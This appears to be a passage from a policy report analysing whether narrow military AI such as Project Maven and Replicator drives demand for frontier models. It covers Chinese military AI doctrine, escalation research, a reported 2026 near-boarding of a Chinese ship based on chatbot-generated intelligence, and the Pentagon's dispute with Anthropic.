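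Chinese procurement records contain some evidence of what the PLA wanted before Replicator. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed more than 66,000 records published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. About a third of the contracts, the largest group, were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, many of them drones.

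Those records leave out secret purchases. They also date from three years before Replicator, so China's interest in autonomous vehicles predates it. The Third Offset could have encouraged that interest, but by 2020 China also had a large civilian drone industry and could learn from other countries' use of military drones.

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and armed ground robots similar to weapons the United States was developing. The similarity doesn't show that China built them in response to Replicator, which Hicks had announced two years earlier. Aircraft and submarines usually take longer than that to develop, so work on some of these systems probably began before the announcement. The parade also doesn't show how many systems are in service or how much they can do without an operator.

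Chinese doctrine is more ambitious than China's hardware. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Chinese theorists expect the advantage to go to the side that best combines human creativity with machine calculation. They want AI to turn sensor data into targets for commanders and to improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Such software might need a broader understanding of a battle than a drone does, so China could respond to American autonomous weapons by building more powerful AI. However, the software could also consist of many specialised programs.

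The PLA's interest in language models fits the same description. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found that PLA researchers wanted generative AI to collect and analyse intelligence and advise commanders. But it judged that the PLA and Chinese defence companies were probably prioritising specialised models adapted for intelligence work, because general ones had limitations. A specialised model usually starts as a general one, so the PLA, like Russia, can benefit from better general models without paying to develop them.

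The PLA may benefit from American models too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported in July that Chinese researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. These researchers want access to frontier AI, but they don't need a Chinese company to reach the frontier first. In November 2026, an American commission said that the PLA was also seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is clearer evidence of demand for more capable AI, although the same chips can also train specialised models.

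China has therefore responded in kind, or at least moved in the same direction. Its armed forces also want more capable AI, but it is much harder to show that American drones caused this.

### Fear for China's nuclear missiles

Chinese military researchers seem more alarmed by AI that could find nuclear missiles than by cheap drones. In November 2026, the New York Times correspondent Chris Buckley published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his findings. The Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's missiles faster in a first strike.

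Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Their forecast doesn't establish that American commanders can or want to decide so quickly, but a Chinese planner who believed it would have to prepare for an attack with almost no warning.

Finding a missile launcher in satellite images is a narrow task, so narrow military AI could be enough to make China fear losing the weapons it would use to retaliate. An interceptor, or a short-range drone that can attack only an invasion fleet, does not threaten those weapons. In Jervis's terms, AI that finds launchers is much closer to an offensive weapon. An American promise to build only narrow AI would therefore do little to reassure China if it still allowed this use.

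China is strengthening its military in ways that do not require AGI. Its new silo fields help to protect its nuclear forces, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. The silos and submarines increase the role of nuclear weapons. China is also responding with more narrow AI, testing software that could help its missiles evade defences.

The silos can't have been a response to recent AI, because satellite images showed them under construction in 2021. Stanciuc quotes Jacob Stokes of CNAS as saying that America's lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worries. If so, the fear might also give China a reason to improve its general AI, but a larger and better-hidden missile force addresses it more directly.

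### Could autonomous weapons make a crisis worse?

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warned early about weapons like those in Replicator. Its argument does not assume superhuman AI. If machines replace soldiers, a government loses fewer people when it attacks and faces less opposition at home. Two major powers might then be quicker to start small clashes, which could grow into a larger war. The danger increases as the weapons improve, even if they kill fewer civilians, because better weapons can replace more soldiers.

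The paper also argues that narrow weapons could intensify competition over general AI. Autonomous weapons depend on AI experts, data and advanced chips, all of which also have civilian uses. Governments that value the weapons may try to deny these resources to rivals, restrict publication and recruit civilian researchers, even if the weapons use only small models. The paper does not measure any of these effects. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before it announced Replicator.

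Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) focuses on the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over choices in battle. A country that expects to lose quickly if it waits has more reason to attack first, and the difficulty of judging a rival's software strengthens that incentive. Narrow systems are fast enough to create it.

War games provide some evidence about how people behave in such crises. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals respond to an attack on one of their aircraft. Teams that lost a drone generally chose milder retaliation than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. The drones were remotely piloted, so the experiment tests the effect of having no crew aboard and can't show what happens when software chooses the targets.

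Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND used a war game to study weapons with more autonomy in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asian crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Some players switched their systems to autonomous operation to show resolve, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it is better evidence that such escalation can happen than of how often it would.

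These results are compatible. Suppose two countries have ten serious incidents a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to war. If drones double the number of incidents but halve the chance that each one leads to war, the overall risk of war stays about the same. Machines that react too quickly for leaders to intervene could raise that risk.

All this research concerns the pressure to fight rather than the pressure to build more powerful systems. A frightening crisis might persuade leaders to limit autonomous weapons, or to buy a more capable system in the hope that it would make fewer mistakes. Neither war game extended to the next year's budget decisions.

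### The Chinese ship

The most serious reported incident between the United States and China involving AI did not involve an autonomous weapon. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, presented the incident as a mistake that could have led to human extinction. The article relies on *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September.

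In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events as CNN's four anonymous sources described it:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest.
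2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look like ordinary, checked intelligence.
4. The military sent aircraft into the air, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

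One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. It also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command had not immediately commented.

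The sources' account supports the claim that American forces nearly boarded the ship, but not Biddle's suggestion that the incident nearly led to human extinction. Even if American forces had boarded, China might have protested, retaliated in a limited way or negotiated the ship's release. War was a real danger, but one source's remark isn't enough to estimate how likely it was.

The incident is also weak evidence against narrow military AI. The chatbot was, by Biddle's account, a large language model, and it was doing work analysts had always done. People chose to trust its answer, and others stopped the operation. The incident is better evidence of the danger of using general AI for a routine task without checking the result, especially while the Pentagon, under its January 2026 strategy, was pushing its forces to use AI more widely.

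There is no sign that the incident made China want stronger AI. Feng's article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Chinese analysts who called for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned against putting speed ahead of verification. These statements were public, and Chinese military planners may have drawn other conclusions in private.

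### China's other reasons for building AI

China might have pursued advanced AI just as quickly if the Pentagon had never announced the Third Offset or Replicator. In July 2017, its government issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a leading AI power by 2030. The plan includes AI for military command, simulations and equipment, but it also covers the economy and society. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* traces much of the plan's approach to two 2016 White House reports on AI research and policy, not to American weapons.

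Chinese military writers complained that AI was advancing quickly in civilian life while the armed forces lagged behind. If demand from the PLA had been driving Chinese AI, military progress would more likely have come first. DeepSeek, the company behind DeepSeek-R1, grew out of a hedge fund. The AI Plus Initiative, which Horowitz and Kahn describe as a plan for widespread adoption, also gives China economic reasons to improve AI regardless of which drones the United States buys.

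Military and commercial motives are hard to separate in China because the government wants civilian technology to serve the armed forces. Its 2017 AI plan made civil-military cooperation one of six main tasks. A company can build a general model to sell to hospitals and banks, and the PLA can later adapt it. American weapons could then increase the PLA's interest in the model without changing how fast the company builds the next one.

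A study could test this by comparing PLA and civilian spending on general models before and after Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. If Replicator pushed China toward more powerful systems, PLA spending should have risen faster than civilian growth alone would explain. The comparison would still have a serious problem, because ChatGPT's launch only nine months earlier, in November 2022, also gave armed forces a reason to take language models more seriously.

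AlphaGo raises the same difficulty for the Third Offset. In both cases, a commercial laboratory had a conspicuous success at about the same time as an American military programme, and that success was more directly connected to general AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* concludes that American success in AI makes Chinese strategists anxious and speeds up Chinese plans. If so, American laboratories probably do more than American drones to make China want stronger AI, and most of that pressure would remain even if the Pentagon showed restraint in its choice of weapons.

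## The Pentagon's move from Project Maven to frontier models

In 2017 the Pentagon began using AI to find objects in drone video. By 2026 it wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their release. This period is the most direct test of whether fielding narrow AI early reduces a military's own demand for more powerful systems, because the Pentagon had almost a decade to decide whether its narrow system was enough.

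### Objects in drone video

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created a team on 26 April to deal with the problem. The team started with video from the campaign against the Islamic State group. It had to label data to train software, find enough computing power, and fit that software into existing military systems in 90-day stages.

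The first software looked for 38 classes of object, according to a 2017 news story on the Department of War's website. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of code inside a larger container of software and hardware. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, Military Embedded Systems reported.

Robert Work wrote in Maven's founding memorandum that the department had to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI, and he planned to extend similar technology to other intelligence work once the video project succeeded. Maven's later growth therefore didn't come only from users discovering that they liked it.

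The project began with $70 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Google supplied some of the early image-recognition software but let its contract lapse in 2019 after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, a software company, became the main contractor, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System. The system puts data from drones, satellites and other sensors on one screen, where commanders can choose targets and assign weapons to them. In 2024 Palantir won a contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. The Pentagon credits Maven with helping to choose targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and with finding hostile vessels in the Red Sea.

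Purpose-built software could have done all of this. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) still describes Maven as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects.

### Language models on classified systems

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's general model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

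The Pentagon used Claude inside Maven to analyse intelligence, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre. In CBS News's *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source said Claude's main task was to look for patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise what it found. Software that recognises 38 kinds of object in a video can't do that work.

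By March 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and American forces were using it in the war with Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day. If reading the background on each one took an analyst an hour (an invented figure), the work would require 125 people on eight-hour shifts. The two kinds of system are complements, because finding targets faster increases the need for a system that can read about them.

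### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. He orders senior leaders and commanders to build an "AI-first" force. They have to ask how they would have designed each task if today's AI had existed at the time, and then redesign it accordingly rather than just add AI to existing work.

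Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to lead the effort. Each has one person in charge, monthly progress reports and six months to produce a first demonstration.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents in managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations |
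| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading American models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents for office work |

Swarm Forge could rely largely on narrow AI. GenAI.mil depends on frontier models by definition, and the two projects that use agents almost certainly do too.

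Hegseth writes that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He tells CDAO to arrange with developers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. If the Pentagon meets this target, most of the lag that Paul Scharre described will disappear for the tasks that language models can do.

Hegseth also says in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

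He doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, at least in the unclassified text. A buyer can want the best model on sale without wanting anyone to build a superintelligence, and a buyer satisfied with today's models might not care whether AGI ever arrives. But the 30-day rule has no upper limit on capability, so it would apply to a far more powerful model as soon as a company released one.

### The dispute with Anthropic

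Hegseth's memorandum also requires that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". The Pentagon was already arguing with Anthropic about this.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions.

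Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the definitions had many grey areas and that it couldn't argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). It also maintained that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited.

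On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

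Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline moved:

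| Date of order | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The Pentagon, within six months; contractors, at once | 27 August for the Pentagon |
| 6 March | The Pentagon, and contractors in their defence work | 2 September |
| 2 April | The same | 29 September |
| 9 July | Contractors of the Air Force Research Laboratory | 1 September |

The March and April orders are almost identical, but the April one no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had temporarily blocked the designation a week earlier, which may explain the change. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, so the removal continued.

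The courts have disagreed about the designations, which Hegseth made under two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Amodei "we are very close here", two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a heavily restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

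### How much the Pentagon depended on Claude

In March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Officials allowed for exemptions where a critical mission had no alternative. A government contracts lawyer quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) expected "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors might struggle to find every trace of Anthropic's code. The March order gave priority to systems supporting nuclear weapons and missile defence, but that doesn't show that any of them used Claude.

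The Washington appeals court also took the dependence seriously when it refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court didn't want to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

The Pentagon nevertheless replaced Claude in just over seven months. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and the work in Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October, more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정 (2026)) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change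 had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Michael had recommended it and Sankar's company sells Maven. There is no public, independent account of how the change affected the quality of the intelligence.

The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic, but it replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI, and there is no sign that it considered going back to purpose-built software. Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because its developer might have fallen behind the frontier. He wanted several suppliers so that the Pentagon would always have a leading model. The dispute therefore seems to have strengthened the Pentagon's interest in staying at the frontier.

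Parts of the government also kept pursuing Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The department was then ordering its staff to remove all of Anthropic's products.

On the other hand, Hegseth was willing to lose a model he had praised rather than accept limits on its use. This fits Max Tegmark's belief that commanders care about controlling their technology. However, Hegseth wanted freedom from the developer's rules, while Tegmark is concerned with whether anyone can control the AI itself.

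### How a narrow system can raise demand for a stronger one

Maven made the Pentagon want frontier models only if it changed something that made those models more attractive or easier to adopt. The order of events doesn't prove that it did.

The clearest way Maven might have led to demand for frontier models is by leaving work it couldn't do. Robert Work created Maven because analysts had too much video, but software that finds more objects leaves people with more findings to compare with other intelligence. Language models took on part of that job, and the evidence for this is good because CBS News and the BBC describe much the same use. However, intelligence agencies had more written reports than they could read long before Maven, so they would have wanted help with them anyway.

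Computing infrastructure probably also mattered. Maven's founders had to find computers to run their software and connect it to military networks. When language models became useful, Maven already had the sensor data, the connections and the users, so adding a model was easier than building a new system. Maven also made it easier to replace one model with another in 2026. Hegseth wants such replacements to become normal and requires AI systems to have parts that other companies can swap without the main contractor's help. Each new frontier model then takes the Pentagon less work to adopt than the one before.

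Stored data gives officials another reason to want better AI. In his strategy, Hegseth counts two decades of data from military and intelligence operations among America's main advantages over its rivals, but calls that advantage "meaningless" if developers and operators can't exploit it. He gives any office that refuses CDAO's request for data seven days to justify the refusal. Maven contributed labelled images, but most of the data would exist without it. The drones and other sensors that collected the data contributed more, and many of them had no AI.

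There is less evidence about trained users, and it mostly concerns people who already use general models. According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's model, Grok, faster than either. One official told Vincent that staff must run any work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another official pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the model to an email inbox, although a Pentagon team had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. People who know what a better tool can do are likely to ask for it, but the second official had learned this from a commercial subscription, not from a military system.

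Maven also gave officials and companies a stake in military AI. More than 100 companies attended its industry day in 2017, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. Palantir now has a large business that gains value as the models it uses improve. Stanley and many of his team at the Pentagon came from the private sector, and Hegseth hopes they will attract others from technology companies (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

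The January strategy strengthens these interests through the budget. Hegseth wants to fund AI projects mainly according to how much people use them and how much they help. Exercises that leave out AI and autonomous systems may lose funding. An office that wants to protect its budget therefore has a reason to use more AI whether or not its work requires it. This could keep demand growing even if the original military need disappeared, but the rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

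### Would the Pentagon have bought frontier models anyway?

Civilian agencies had nothing like Maven, but they adopted the same models at about the same time as the Pentagon. In August 2025, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. When Trump issued his ban six months later, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were among the agencies that had to cut off access. The models' general usefulness therefore probably explains most of the Pentagon's interest too. Maven may explain why the armed forces put a model on classified systems so early and used it in choosing targets.

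Some people, including Hill and Gerras (2024), also argue for more powerful military AI for reasons that don't depend on any earlier system. An official convinced by such arguments would have wanted frontier models even if Maven had failed or Work had never created it.

Maven is also a particular kind of narrow AI, one that processes information, and information is more useful to someone who can process more of it. Unlike an interceptor, it was never meant to remove a threat, so its history can't establish whether a country with excellent missile defences would lose interest in general AI. Replicator can't establish this either, because the Pentagon fielded so few of its drones. But the Pentagon's demand for general AI rose sharply while Maven was succeeding, which contradicts the hope that the owner of any useful narrow system will be content with it.

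It is much less clear that this demand made companies build stronger models. Claude and ChatGPT were commercial products before the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Hegseth's plan assumes that private development will continue, since he wants to use the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that investors are putting into American AI. The four agreements of 2025 are worth at most $400 million a year, less than half a per cent of even $100 billion. That total excludes later deals, such as the one OpenAI announced after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, but they would have to be far larger to be significant next to private investment.

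But direct sales understate the Pentagon's influence. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth no more than $100 million a year on average, or at most 5 per cent of a $2 billion loss. The rest of the lost revenue would have come from other customers, including defence contractors. Over a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high figure, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

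A developer that wants to sell to large companies therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon buys little. This influence doesn't necessarily speed up frontier AI. In 2026 the Pentagon used it to punish one leading developer and move its own business to others, which could have either sped up or slowed development overall.
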